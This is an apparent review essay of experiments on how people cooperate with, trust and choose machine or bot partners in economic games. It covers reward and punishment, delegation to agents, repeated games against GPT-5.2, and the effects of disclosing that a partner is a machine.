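A reward cost the giver 4 points and gave the recipient 12, while a punishment cost the punisher 4 points and took 12 from the target. A player who kept all 20 points instead of contributing them gained 12, so a single punishment cancelled the benefit of free-riding. Rewards could be more lucrative than the public good. If all four players rewarded each other, each paid 12 points and received 36, a gain of 24 per round, whereas each player gained only 12 if everyone contributed fully.

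When people could only reward their partners, they did so at 73% of opportunities with partners they believed were human and 47% with supposed machines. When they could also punish, the reward rates fell to 46% and 31%. They punished human partners at only 2% to 3% of opportunities and supposed machines at about 4%, too seldom for the researchers to model the difference. The threat of punishment still seems to have raised contributions.

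Rewards or punishments alone increased cooperation with supposed machines, but only the combination closed the gap with supposed humans. An unplanned analysis suggests why. When only rewards were available, people who received two or three rewards from supposed machines cut their next contribution, as if testing how little they could give and still be rewarded. They did not do this with supposed humans, or with supposed machines that could also punish. The behaviour resembles the exploitation of cooperative machines in one-shot games, and here a small risk of retaliation was apparently enough to discourage it.

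The gap may also have narrowed partly because people gave less to each other. When people had both tools rather than only one, they contributed 1.8 points more to supposed machines and 1.0 point less to humans. The drop in contributions to humans could be chance, but if it is real, it accounts for more than a third of the narrowing. Makovi and colleagues also recruited people for each version on different days, so the versions may have drawn slightly different participants.

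### Trust and agreement about norms

In a common pot, people cannot easily treat a machine differently from the people beside it. Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues (2023), in *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms*, gave them separate decisions about each. Their main experiment had 3,761 participants and four roles:

- A helper could split money equally with a beneficiary or keep it all.
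- A beneficiary started with nothing and made no decisions.
- A punisher could give up a quarter of her own money to halve the money of a helper who had kept everything.
- A trustor learned what either the helper or the punisher had done and decided how much to send that player in a trust game.

Bots could fill every role except trustor. People shared with 86% of human beneficiaries and 59% of bots. Punishers acted against 48% of people who had refused to share with a person, but only 27% of those who had refused to share with a bot. They also acted against 42% of bots that had refused to share with a person, and the difference from the 48% for people could be chance.

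Trustors sent 68% of their money to a person who had shared with another person and 14% to one who had not, a difference of 54 percentage points. The difference was only 36 points when the person had the chance to share with a bot, mostly because trustors were less suspicious of people who had given a bot nothing. It was 45 points when a bot had the chance to share with a person. Punishing someone who had refused to share with a person increased the share sent by 21 points, but punishing someone who had refused to share with a bot increased it by only 5, which gives people little reason to defend a machine.

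Makovi and colleagues suspected that people were unsure what others considered right when a bot was involved. They asked another sample to guess how many participants thought helpers should share. For each additional 10 percentage points of agreement a participant expected, the gap in their stated trust between helpers who shared and those who did not grew by about 2.6 points.

In two further experiments, trustors were told that most people thought helpers should share. In the first, the message increased the trust that bots gained by sharing from 44 to 55 points, but had no clear effect on the trust gained by people who shared with bots. In the second, it increased the trust gained by people who shared with bots from 37 to 46 points, but had no clear effect for bots that shared. Both analyses included only trustors who believed the message. The results suggest that telling trustors about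 this agreement can increase the trust helpers gain by sharing, but they don't reliably show which helpers benefit.

### Whether groups protect the machine or hide its exploitation

People may exploit a machine less in a group than in a pair because they apply the same norms to every group member. Or they may care as little about the machine as they do in pairs, but be unable to take from it without also taking from the people in the group.

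When people played with three supposed machines and saw only totals, they held back an extra 12% to 20% of their points. If this effect were proportional to the share of partners who are machines, one machine among three partners would reduce contributions by about 4 to 7 tokens in the 100-token game, where the interval reported by Mutzner and colleagues stops at 3.75. The actual effect therefore seems slightly smaller than the proportional estimate, but the two games differ in length, payoffs and participants, and the interval is probably too narrow. In 2021 and 2022, Makovi and colleagues also ran some groups with one or two supposed machines in which players saw only totals, and these groups contributed as much as all-human groups.

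When people can single out the machine, they again treat it worse, as the helpers did when they shared less with bots than with people. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* describes a paired game in which people exchanged messages with each new partner before choosing whether to cooperate. They cooperated less with language-model agents designed to be cooperative than with other people, but as much with agents designed to be fair as with people.

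The more likely explanation is that people's attitudes to the machine stay the same and the presence of human members protects it. Contributions do hold up, but this protection may disappear once players can see what each member contributes and direct their responses at particular members. The decisive experiment would place one machine that players know is a machine in a group of people and let players do both.

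Language models may also behave differently from the scripts and disguised people in these experiments. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, became free-riders in groups made up only of language models. In the route-choice game in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), rooms of 20 players contained 5, 10 or 15 GPT agents, and people and agents responded to the same warning in opposite ways. The number of agents in a group could also change the results of a public-goods game, even if labelling players as human or machine has no effect.

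### Delegating to an agent in a group

An artificial agent can also play on behalf of a group member. Researchers have tested this in the collective-risk dilemma, a public-goods game with a target. Each player starts with 40 units and can contribute up to 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group reaches the target, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, they lose it with a known probability.

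*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) used groups of six, a target of 120 units and a 90% risk of loss. If everyone gave 2 units a round, the group reached the target and each player kept 20.

| Who played | Groups | Reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12 | 67% |
| Ready-made agents that participants chose | 15 | 87% |
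| Agents that participants customised | 8 | 88% |
| People together with agents from successful groups | 16 | 69% |

With both kinds of delegating group combined, 20 of 23 groups succeeded, compared with 8 of 12 groups that did not delegate. This apparent benefit of delegating could easily be chance. Participants wrongly believed that agents would contribute less than people.

A larger experiment found no such advantage. In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025), 460 people played two games in groups of four, with a target of 80 and a 50% risk. Those who delegated filled in a table that set their agent's first contribution and its response to the others' average contribution in the previous round. They could also choose a pot size at which the agent would switch to a second set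 of responses. They could reprogram the agent between games but not during a game.

At a 50% risk, giving 2 units a round and giving nothing both leave a player with 20 units on average. Narrowly missing the target is much worse. If each player gives 19 units, the group reaches only 76, and each player has a 50% chance of losing the remaining 21, which leaves 10.5 on average.

When players could give any whole number from 0 to 4, 91% of the groups that played for themselves reached the target in both games, compared with about half of the delegating groups. When the choices were 0, 2 and 4, success rates did not differ significantly, although delegating groups contributed more. Their average total was about 92 in the first game and, after reprogramming, almost exactly 80 in the second.

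An average of 80 units across groups is not enough, because one group's surplus cannot cover another's shortfall. A person who sees 74 units in the pot near the end can add more, but an agent has to follow its table. Most agents also responded to what others gave, so their contributions depended on their partners' programs, which the people delegating could not have known in advance. Only 16 of the 284 people who delegated set up an agent that always gave the same amount after the first round. Groups mostly missed the target because they could not correct small errors in time, not because their members had programmed the agents to free-ride.

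People who had delegated gave more in the second game if their group had failed the first. Among groups that played for themselves, those that had failed gave less than those that had succeeded. Terrucha and colleagues suggest that people may see an agent's low contribution as a mistake rather than a betrayal. But some of the increase was to be expected, because members of failed groups had given too little and had more room to increase their contributions. The contrast with groups that played for themselves is also uncertain, because only seven of those groups failed the first game.

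### Simulated groups

Computer models can explore many more groups than an experiment can, but their simulated players follow rules that the researchers choose. *Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2024) compares simulated players who make mistakes when choosing or programming an agent with players who make mistakes while playing for themselves. Choosing the wrong ready-made agent did less damage than mistakes during play at error rates up to about 45%, and programming errors did less damage at rates up to about 16%. This seems to conflict with the experiment in which delegating groups did worse, but the simulated players reacted only to the previous round, so they could not top up a nearly full pot, which is what gave real people their advantage.

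Adding cooperative bots to a simulated population can raise or lower cooperation among the other players. Si, He and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative bots exhibit nuanced effects on cooperation across strategic frameworks*, added bots to populations playing a prisoner's dilemma. The bots increased cooperation when players copied each other almost at random. When players met only their neighbours and closely copied whoever earned most, the bots reduced cooperation in two of the three versions of the model, probably because a defector next to a reliable cooperator earns a lot and the neighbours copy the defector.

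In *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity*, Pires and Santos (2025) modelled players who help only those with a good reputation. Each player forms her own opinion of the others, so someone who refuses to help a cheat can look like a cheat to anyone who thinks well of the person refused. Adding an agent with a fixed strategy made opinions more consistent and increased cooperation, even when players met it only occasionally. The model assumes that people judge the agent only by whether it helps, but judge each other by whom they help as well.

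## Repeated games with a machine partner

Repeating a game can make cooperation profitable even for a player who does not care what her partner earns, because a partner she cheats now may stop cooperating later. Repetition could therefore reduce the machine penalty without making people care more about machines.

### When cooperation pays

*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) used a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player earned 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one player defected, the defector earned 37 points and the cooperator earned nothing. After every round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing.

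A partner playing grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects, then defects in every later round. Against this partner, a player who defects now gains 7 points this round (37 instead of 30) but loses 13 in every later round (17 instead of 30). If the chance of another round is δ, she can expect δ/(1 − δ) later rounds. Cooperating therefore earns her at least as much as defecting when 13 × δ/(1 − δ) is at least 7, or δ is at least 0.35. When the chance of another round is 80%, she can expect four more rounds, so defecting gains her 7 points now and loses her 52 later. Over the whole game, she averages 150 points if she always cooperates and 105 if she always defects.

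But she cannot be sure that her partner plays grim trigger. If it always defects, she loses 17 points by cooperating in the first round. She gains 45 points by cooperating with a grim-trigger partner, so cooperating has the higher expected payoff if she thinks the chance of meeting one is above 17/62, or about 27%. If both players expect defection, they will still defect, and neither has a reason to change.

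The random ending can also give selfish players a reason to cooperate. If they both knew which round was the last, they would defect in it whatever had happened before. They would then have no reason to cooperate in the second-to-last round, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

A player who defects every round against a machine that always cooperates averages 185 points, so a selfish person has a reason to cooperate only if the machine retaliates. In an online experiment, Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) replaced human opponents with learning algorithms, some of which imitated people while others maximised profit. A theoretical threshold for cooperation predicted people's choices better when they faced the profit-maximising algorithms.

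### Playing against GPT-5.2

Anwar and Georgalos had 234 students at two British universities play seven of these games between March and June 2026. Most played against GPT-5.2, an OpenAI language model, and knew it. The model started each game with no memory of earlier ones. Some participants could chat with it before the first round of each game, some before every round and some not at all. Students in another group played against each other and could chat before every round.

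The researchers also estimated which strategies best fitted participants' choices. The table leaves out two less common strategies.

| Partner and chat | Rounds in which people cooperated | Always defect | Always cooperate | Tit for tat | Grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no chat | 49% | 40% | 6% | 9% | 40% |
| AI, chat before the first round | 84% | 2% | 14% | 8% | 56% |
| AI, chat before every round | 85% | 6% | 40% | 0% | 12% |
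| Person, chat before every round | 76% | 5% | 15% | 40% | 28% |

Without chat, GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in nearly every game, while only 50% to 65% of people did. When cooperation broke down, the person had almost always defected first. This resembles the exploitation of cooperative machines in one-shot games, but here it was unprofitable because GPT-5.2 mostly played tit for tat. Someone who kept defecting earned 37 points the first time and 17 in each round after that. Some participants seem to have learned this, as the share of rounds in which both sides cooperated rose from 34% in the first three games to 52% in the last three.

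A single conversation before the game raised people's cooperation by 35 percentage points, far more than this experience did. Chatting before every round added less than one further point, compared with about 11 in Fabian Dvorak and Sebastian Fehrler's earlier experiment between people. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that later conversations help people restore cooperation after a defection, and that there was little to restore with GPT-5.2 because it rarely defected first.

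People who could chat before every round cooperated about eight points more with the AI than with another person, a difference of borderline statistical significance. In the last three games, the difference shrank to three points and could easily be due to chance. There was no sign of a machine penalty in either comparison.

The cause is in some doubt because the researchers ran both conditions with AI chat in Lancaster and the no-chat and human-partner conditions in Birmingham. Comparing chat with no chat, or the AI with a person, therefore also compares two groups of students. Differences between the groups are unlikely to explain a 35-point effect, but they could explain an eight-point one. The experiment also had no human pairs without chat, so it cannot show whether conversation removed a machine penalty or whether this game never had one.

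### Forgiveness, promises and threats

The strategy estimates suggest that people reciprocate a human partner's choices but cooperate with the AI whatever it does. This interpretation is tentative because always cooperating, tit for tat and grim trigger produce the same choices until somebody defects. When people chatted with the AI before every round, only 16% of rounds came after a defection.

In this condition, the person also defected first in 95% of the games where cooperation broke down. Someone who defects, suffers the AI's retaliation and goes back to cooperating may only be making amends, but she will look like an unconditional cooperator in the estimates.

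Whether making amends restores cooperation depends on the machine. Without chat, GPT-5.2 retaliated after almost every defection, for 2.4 rounds on average. In about 60% of cases, it kept defecting until the game ended. People were much more forgiving. With chat before every round, the average punishment fell to 0.85 rounds, which suggests that conversation can help repair cooperation as well as start it.

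Anwar and Georgalos also conclude that participants kept their promises to cooperate but carried out only half of their threats. Their counts do not support this conclusion about people, because they combine participants' messages with the AI's. In the every-round condition, people threatened punishment in 1.6% of their 849 conversations with the AI, or about 14 times. The paper counts 108 threats that were put to the test, so at least 94 of them must have come from GPT-5.2. Nearly all of the conditional promises to cooperate also came from GPT-5.2. The figures therefore mostly reflect the behavior of the model, which reliably kept its promises and often punished less than it had threatened.

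### An earlier algorithm that could talk

Cheap talk is economists' term for messages that are free to send and not binding. *Cooperating with Machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2017) showed its value before language models could hold a conversation. The paper, published in *Nature Communications* in 2018, introduced an algorithm called S# (pronounced "S sharp").

S# first computes a set of possible strategies from the rules of the game. It estimates the most each could earn and sets aside those that fall short of a target, the average payoff it currently treats as achievable. Among the rest, it prefers strategies that fit its partner's latest proposal. It follows the chosen strategy for several rounds, adjusts the target based on what it has earned, and chooses again. Its messages come from a fixed list and describe the strategy it is following, so they usually match its next moves.

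In the final study, 66 volunteers played three repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, with each other and with S#. Neither human pairs nor pairs of a person and S# cooperated often without messages. Mutual cooperation doubled in both kinds of pair when players could exchange messages, although S# sent more threats and less praise than people did.

Two copies of the algorithm S# cooperated more than two people did. Many participants abandoned cooperation that had been going well, which almost always lowered their own earnings, and a sizeable share broke their word. Crandall and colleagues estimate that if people had avoided both mistakes, human pairs would have done nearly as well as pairs of S#.

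The screen did not show whether the partner was a person or a machine, and many participants could not tell. The experiment therefore shows that a machine's behavior and messages can get people to cooperate, but it does not measure the effect of telling them that their partner is a machine.

### Talking to a new partner every time

Conversation could also reduce the machine penalty between players who never meet again. In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) tested this with 1,152 students in three Chinese cities. Every student played ten prisoner's dilemmas, each with a new partner, so nobody could repay or punish a partner in a later round. Students could still learn what to expect from partners of that kind.

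The partners were either other students or agents built on GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. Before choosing, each player sent two messages. Players in half of the groups learned from the instructions whether their partner was a human or an "intelligent machine", and players in the other groups read that it could be either.

The researchers used prompts to give each agent one of three personas. Selfish agents pursued their own points, and cooperative agents aimed to help their human partner. Fair agents weighed their own interest against the common interest, leaning slightly towards their own. The prompts did not include instructions to cooperate or defect, or to keep or break a promise.

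People cooperated about as much with fair agents they knew to be machines as with human partners, and the small difference could be due to chance. They cooperated less with the cooperative agents, even though those agents kept every promise, and least with the selfish agents. The main results were the same when the instructions didn't say whether the partner was a human or a machine.

"Imperfectly fair" means that the fair agents sometimes agreed to cooperate and then defected. People who read the agents' written reasoning attributed this mainly to aversion to risk or to unequal outcomes. Wang and colleagues liken it to strong reciprocity, a willingness to cooperate but also to stop when others don't return the favour. The comparison is loose because both players chose at the same time, so an agent that broke its word did not know whether its partner would keep hers.

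Broken promises may not have helped the fair agents either. Across all three personas, people cooperated most with agents that broke a few of their promises, about 18% based on the published coefficients. If those coefficients come from a standard logistic model, cooperation at that rate was at most six percentage points higher than with agents that never broke a promise. The personas also differed in what they wrote and how often they cooperated, and any of these differences could have produced this pattern.

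People more often reached an agreement to cooperate with fair agents than with other people, but they were less likely to keep it. These differences offset each other, so overall cooperation rates were equal. People broke more of their agreements with the fair agents even though they rated them as more trustworthy, likeable and fair than human partners.

The journal version, *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (*National Science Review*, April 2026), more clearly defines the cooperative norm that the researchers credit the fair agents with establishing. The norm is what participants believed most others did, not necessarily what they thought was right. Participants earned a bonus for guessing how often others in their condition had cooperated, and their guesses were highest with the fair agents. With the cooperative agents, guesses were split, with some participants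 expecting others to exploit the agents and some expecting others to reciprocate.

Of everything in the survey, these beliefs were most closely related to people's own cooperation. But participants gave their guesses after playing, so the guesses cannot show that believing in the norm made people cooperate. Someone who had cooperated for ten rounds may have assumed that others did the same.

### How people react to bad returns

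In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, both players' choices affect how the game develops. A repeated trust game with a scripted trustee is simpler, because the trustor can only learn how often her trust pays off and decide whether to keep trusting.

Tan, Li and Wu (2025), in *Who is More Trustworthy, AI or Humans?*, had 148 people play 20 rounds with each of six trustees. A program controlled all the trustees, but labels and pictures presented them as humans or AIs. The program returned money with a fixed probability of 25%, 50% or 75%, which participants did not know. The supposed humans and AIs behaved alike on average, so any difference in trust comes from the label.

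Participants at first invested about equally often in human and AI trustees, but over the rounds they came to invest more often in the AIs. The difference appeared after losses, when participants were less likely to stop investing in an AI than in a person. After a good return, they treated the two alike.

To explain this, Tan and colleagues fitted a reinforcement-learning model, which describes how people adjust their expectations to results. In its standard form, a participant assigns a value V to investing in a trustee. After a result worth r, V becomes V + α(r − V), where α is the learning rate. They estimated separate learning rates for good and bad results. If V is 0.5 and a loss counts as 0, a learning rate of 0.4 lowers V to 0.3, while a rate of 0.2 lowers it only to 0.4.

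The model also includes a starting value and a temperature, which sets how loosely choices follow values. At a low temperature, a participant nearly always invests when investing looks better than keeping the money, and her choices become more random as the temperature rises. With AI trustees, the learning rate for bad results was lower and the temperature was higher, but the starting value and the learning rate for good results did not differ.

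Tan and colleagues interpret the lower learning rate as tolerance and the higher temperature as exploration. A higher temperature could also mean that participants paid less attention to what the AI did. Consistent with this, the return probability had no significant effect on how investment in AIs changed over time, whereas investment in human trustees fell fastest when they returned money least often. Random choice can't be the whole explanation, however, because the estimated eventual level of investment was higher for AIs than for humans at every return probability.

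It can be sensible to react less to a single loss from a program than to one from a person. A participant who thinks the program returns money at a fixed rate should treat one loss as weak evidence, while a person who keeps the money may have decided to continue doing so. But 20 rounds were enough to learn something about each trustee, and a trustor who overlooks the difference between a 25% and a 75% return rate will trust a bad machine for too long.

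### When trust in a machine falls faster

Liefooghe, Min and Aarts (2023), in *The effects of social presence on cooperative trust with algorithms*, found nearly the opposite. Their 101 participants played two sets of 64 rounds against a program that honoured trust 75% of the time in one set and 25% in the other. The participants alternated between trusting the program and deciding whether to honour its trust.

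One group of participants believed they were playing against the experimenter, whom they had met on a video call. A second group knew they were playing against an algorithm. A third group also knew this, but the experimenter who had programmed the algorithm greeted them on a call and stayed online.

| Supposed opponent | Granted trust | Honoured trust |
|---|---|---|
| The experimenter | 43% | 34% |
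| An algorithm, with the experimenter online | 30% | 23% |
| An algorithm alone | 23% | 20% |

People trusted the algorithm alone significantly less than the supposed person, and their trust in it fell faster over the rounds. The differences in how often they honoured trust could be due to chance, though that rate also fell faster with the algorithm alone.

Liefooghe and colleagues conclude that another person's presence can reduce distrust of an algorithm, but the evidence is weak. Average trust with the experimenter online did not differ significantly from trust in the algorithm alone, and the slower decline in trust narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). The video call may also have made participants take the task more seriously, especially as their points were worth nothing.

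Several differences could explain why Tan and colleagues found more trust in machines over time and Liefooghe and colleagues found less. In Tan and colleagues' study, participants only invested, and each met both human and machine trustees. In Liefooghe and colleagues' study, each participant played with one kind of partner, labelled an "opponent". The only human partner was the experimenter, whom participants had just met and may have found harder to cheat than a program. The roles also alternated, so participants could take revenge for a betrayal. No experiment has changed these features one at a time.

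### Does the reason for a loss matter?

People might excuse a machine's selfishness more readily than its mistakes, because they expect machines to be competent but do not expect them to care. Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues tested predictions of this kind with 44 people in *Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions*. Participants started with $50 and lent up to $13 a round to a partner, who collected boxes in a virtual maze and sent some money back. The partner seemed to be either a person or a small humanoid robot called NAO, but the researchers had recorded every action in advance.

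In the third and fourth of five rounds, the partner gave the participant a poor return on their loan for one of three reasons: it performed badly, it returned less than it had promised, or it collected mainly red boxes, which paid only the partner. The participant got back the same amount in each case.

Poor running lowered ratings of the partner's ability the most. Otherwise, the reason for the failing made no detectable difference to ratings or lending, and participants reacted to the robot's failings much as they did to the person's. Over the five rounds, they came to lend more to the robot than to the person. With only about seven people in each combination of partner and failing, the experiment could have missed quite large differences. Still, it doesn't support the idea that people lose trust in a robot faster than in a person after a mistake.

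### When experience closes the gap

Repeating a game does not by itself remove the machine penalty. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, people cooperated somewhat less with supposed machines than with a supposed person, even over 50 rounds. Liefooghe and colleagues' participants trusted the algorithm less as they gained experience with it.

The gap seems to close when people can quickly learn that a machine will cooperate and that they will lose by cheating it. They can learn both in a minute or two of conversation before play, whereas participants who could not talk to GPT-5.2 were still learning them after several games. The machine still has to behave as it says it will.

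Experience is less likely to change how much people feel they owe a machine. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, note that people may expect a machine to cooperate while feeling less obliged to cooperate in return. If so, fear of losing the machine's future cooperation may partly replace obligation as a reason to cooperate with it. The broken agreements in Wang and colleagues' experiment fit this account, since none of those partners would meet again. To test it, researchers could announce in advance which round of a repeated game will be the last. If people cooperate with machines out of self-interest, those who have cooperated equally with human and machine partners until then should defect more often against the machine in that round.

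## Experiments on disclosure and the choice of partner

Some laws now require disclosure, which means telling people which of their partners are machines. If people cooperate less once they know this, developers have a reason to withhold it. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, measured how much disclosure reduces cooperation by separately varying what the partner was and what participants were told about it.

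In their experiment, 698 people in the United States and Canada played at least 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. About half had a human partner, and the rest played with S++, the learning algorithm that Crandall and colleagues extended with messages to make S#. S++ rewards cooperation, forgives occasional lapses and punishes prolonged defection. Within each half, the researchers correctly told some participants whether their partner was a human or a machine and told the others the opposite.

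Averaged over what they believed about their partner, participants cooperated in 46% of rounds with S++ and 41% with a person. The program did better mainly because cooperation between people declined over the rounds, while cooperation with S++ held steady. But people who knew that S++ was a bot cooperated about ten percentage points less than those who took it for a person. That cancelled the program's advantage, and for much of the game there was less cooperation with it than between people who knew they were both human.

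The label still affected participants after 50 rounds. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues attribute this to a bias that people had before they started playing. Yet in the first round, when participants knew only the label, the gap was small enough to be due to chance. It became clear in the second and third rounds, regardless of what the partner had done earlier.

S++ may have helped to sustain the gap. Like S#, it has a target payoff, which starts at the value of mutual cooperation. When people defect, the target falls and S++ makes fewer attempts to restore cooperation. The target fell further when people knew they were playing with a bot. A little extra defection early on could therefore have made S++ less cooperative, which gave people more reason to defect. The ten points are the total effect of disclosure in this game, not the effect of the label alone.

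The researchers also tried a simple remedy, telling another 190 people that their partner was a bot and that data suggested people did better if they treated it like a human. They cooperated no more than people who had not received this advice.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues suggest that people might agree to let machines hide what they are, much as orchestras hold auditions behind a screen. This would have to be a general policy, because a machine cannot ask someone for permission to pass as human without revealing that it is a machine. But hiding machines has a drawback that this experiment could not show, because each participant had one partner and no way to leave, and so did not need to learn how machines and people differ.

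### Choosing between a person and a bot

Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*, gave people that choice. (This is a different team from the one behind *When Trust Collides*.) They ran three experiments with 975 people in the United Kingdom and the United States, using a trust game with one trustor, called the selector, and two possible trustees, called candidates. Each round went as follows:

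1. The selector received 10 points and met two randomly drawn candidates.
2. She sent both of them the same question. Each candidate replied, and all three players saw the replies.
3. She gave her 10 points to one of the candidates or kept them. If she gave them away, they became 30.
4. Without knowing her choice, each candidate decided how many of the 30 points he would return if she picked him.
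5. All three players saw everyone's decisions. The candidate she had not picked earned nothing.

Each group had five selectors and ten candidates, and the same trio never met twice. Since everyone was anonymous, no candidate could build a personal reputation. A selector could learn only how candidates behaved in general, or how a particular kind of candidate behaved if she could recognise that kind.

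The first experiment had 15 all-human groups and 15 groups in which five of the ten candidates were bots. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote the bots' messages and chose their returns. The researchers gave it the rules and an invented persona for each bot, but no advice on strategy. They did not tell participants that bots were playing.

The bots returned 19.1 points on average, with little variation, while the people in the same groups returned an average of 11.4. The bots also kept their promises more reliably. Their replies averaged 120 characters, compared with 48 for people. A selector who always picked the longer reply would have chosen a bot in 95% of the rounds in which one was available.

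Yet selectors picked people in 45% of rounds and bots in 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. They made the most profitable choice in 57% of rounds, compared with 68% in the all-human groups. They still earned more than selectors in those groups, because even when poorly informed they often chose a generous bot.

### Credit and blame for the wrong candidates

Hiding which candidates were bots prevented a penalty, as it had when participants could not tell whether ChatGPT or a person was deciding. But it also kept selectors from learning whom to prefer. In every round, selectors stated how much they expected each candidate to return.

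| Candidates | Expected return | Actual return |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden bots | 13.7 | 19.1 |
| People in groups with hidden bots | 12.8 | 11.4 |
| People in all-human groups | 12.8 | 12.3 |

Selectors expected almost the same from bots and people, underestimating the bots by more than 5 points and overestimating the people by more than 1. In the all-human groups, selectors' expectations were about right.

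Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues' *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, a conference paper on the first two experiments, shows how selectors' error about people grew. In the first round, selectors expected 11.8 points from people, who returned 12.9. By the last round they expected 13.7, and people returned only 9.7. Investing in a person then lost money on average, although selectors thought it was profitable. Most of the change came from people returning less. People in the all-human groups also returned less over time, but selectors in those groups noticed the decline.

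The same paper tests whether selectors simply disliked the bots' style. After controlling for how much selectors expected from each candidate, it finds no sign that they avoided bots.

The researchers' explanation is misattribution. Selectors credited people with some of the bots' generosity and blamed bots for some of the people's selfishness. To test this, the researchers extended the kind of learning model that Tan and colleagues used, so that each return R can change a selector's expectations of both kinds of candidate, at separate learning rates:

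- After a bot's return, she changes her expectation of bots by α₁(R − B) and her expectation of people by α₂(R − B), where B is what she expected from a bot.
- After a person's return, she does the same with two further rates, and B is what she expected from a person.

Misattribution means that results from one kind of candidate change expectations of the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a selector expects 13 points from either kind. She picks a bot that returns 19, then a person who returns 9. If her learning rate is 0.3 and she attributes each result correctly, she then expects 14.8 from bots and 11.8 from people. If each result also changes her expectation of the other kind at a rate of 0.2, she expects about 13.8 from bots and 12.6 from people. The gap shrinks from 3 points to about 1, although the returns are the same.

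When bots were hidden, this model predicted expectations no better than a simpler one in which selectors had a single expectation for everybody. "Misattribution" may therefore be too elaborate a name for the mistake, since selectors may never have sorted the candidates into kinds. Mixing the two kinds together also can't fully explain the mistake, because the average return across bots and people was about 15 points, more than selectors expected from either. Selectors had started with low expectations and had only nine rounds to raise them.

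### Two opposite effects of disclosure

In the second experiment, the researchers told everyone that some candidates could be bots. In half of the groups, an icon also showed which candidates were bots. These groups played ten rounds.

| With disclosure | Picked a bot | Picked a person | Kept the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two rounds | 36% | 53% | 11% |
| Second half of the game | 54% | 39% | 7% |

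Disclosure made selectors less likely to pick bots at first and more likely to pick them later. The shift was larger than it looks, because two of every nine pairs of candidates contained no bot. Even a selector who always wanted a bot could have picked one only 78% of the time. Assuming selectors invested equally often whatever the pair, those choosing between a bot and a person picked the person about two thirds of the time at first and the bot nearly two thirds of the time later. With only 15 groups, both differences in the table barely pass the usual 5% significance threshold, but the third experiment found the same reversal.

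Low expectations cannot explain why selectors avoided bots at the start, because in the first two rounds they expected about 13.7 points from a bot and 12.1 from a person. They may have wanted a person to receive the 30 points, since a bot's earnings might benefit nobody. Choosing a person would then have been a small act of generosity that meant giving up between one and two points in expected returns. The bots in this condition actually returned about 7 points more than people did, so selectors later learned that they were giving up much more than they had expected. This is only one possible reading, because the experiment did not vary who benefited from the bots' earnings.

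The icons let selectors form separate expectations of bots and people. In the learning model, a disappointing return from a person now hardly lowered their expectations of bots. Selectors also learned to believe bots' promises and to discount people's. They still underestimated the bots, but less than before.

Human candidates did little to win selectors back. They did not write like the bots or match the bots' generosity, and they returned less as selectors turned away from them. A candidate who returned more would have paid the whole cost alone, while the resulting improvement in the reputation of people in general would have benefited four others as well.

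The third experiment ran for 18 rounds. With disclosure, selectors again moved from people to bots. Without it, they also became less willing to pick people, but they kept their points more often rather than picking more bots. They still invested in about 91% of rounds in the second half (50% in bots and 41% in people), but keeping their points reduced their earnings because half of the candidates were returning nearly twice what a selector gave them. Selectors whose expectations had been furthest off were the most likely to stop investing.

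### When there is nothing to learn from the label

Experience with the partners overcame the effect of the label in these experiments, but not in the one by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues. The bots available to selectors were far more generous than people, and selectors could compare the two on the same screen. S++ was only slightly better than people at getting partners to cooperate, and participants who played with it had no human partner for comparison. Picking the better partner also required only self-interest, whereas cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma means passing up an immediate gain.

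Experience may not change the penalty for being seen as a machine when the supposed machines do not differ from people. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 people in the United States bargain over 12 points in groups of three. Any two players could agree on a split and leave the third with nothing. The screen labelled each opponent as human or AI, but people made every decision, and they did not know which label others saw for them.

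In mixed groups, players labelled AI earned about 18% less than players labelled human. They took part in 83.5% of final agreements, compared with 88.2% for players labelled human, but about 70% of the earnings gap came from the worse terms they received in the agreements they joined. The earnings gap barely changed over ten rounds with the same partners. It was about as large when the instructions described the AI as deciding for a person, although the estimate does not rule out a modest difference.

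Godazgar and colleagues' results suggest how such a penalty can sustain itself. When human-labelled players faced one AI-labelled and one human-labelled opponent, their opening offers averaged 2.4 points to the AI-labelled opponent and 3.3 to the human-labelled one. The AI-labelled players did not know why they received low offers and still joined most agreements, so players who made low offers had little reason to think them a mistake.

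### If some of the machines defected

The most important limit of the partner-selection experiments is that all the bots were generous and none of them adapted. GPT-4o had no memory of earlier rounds, so it could not learn how little it needed to return. The researchers gave five other language models the same instructions, and all but one, a small Mistral model, returned more than people did. Selectors who learned to trust any partner with a bot icon were therefore right only because the researchers had put generous bots in the game.

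No experiment has repeated this game with a mixture of generous and defecting bots, so the effects of such a mixture can only be inferred. Suppose that some machine trustees return nothing, while the rest return 19.2 points and people return 12.2, as the disclosed bots and the people did in the second experiment. A selector who keeps her points has 10. She can tell from the icon which candidates are machines, but not which machines defect.

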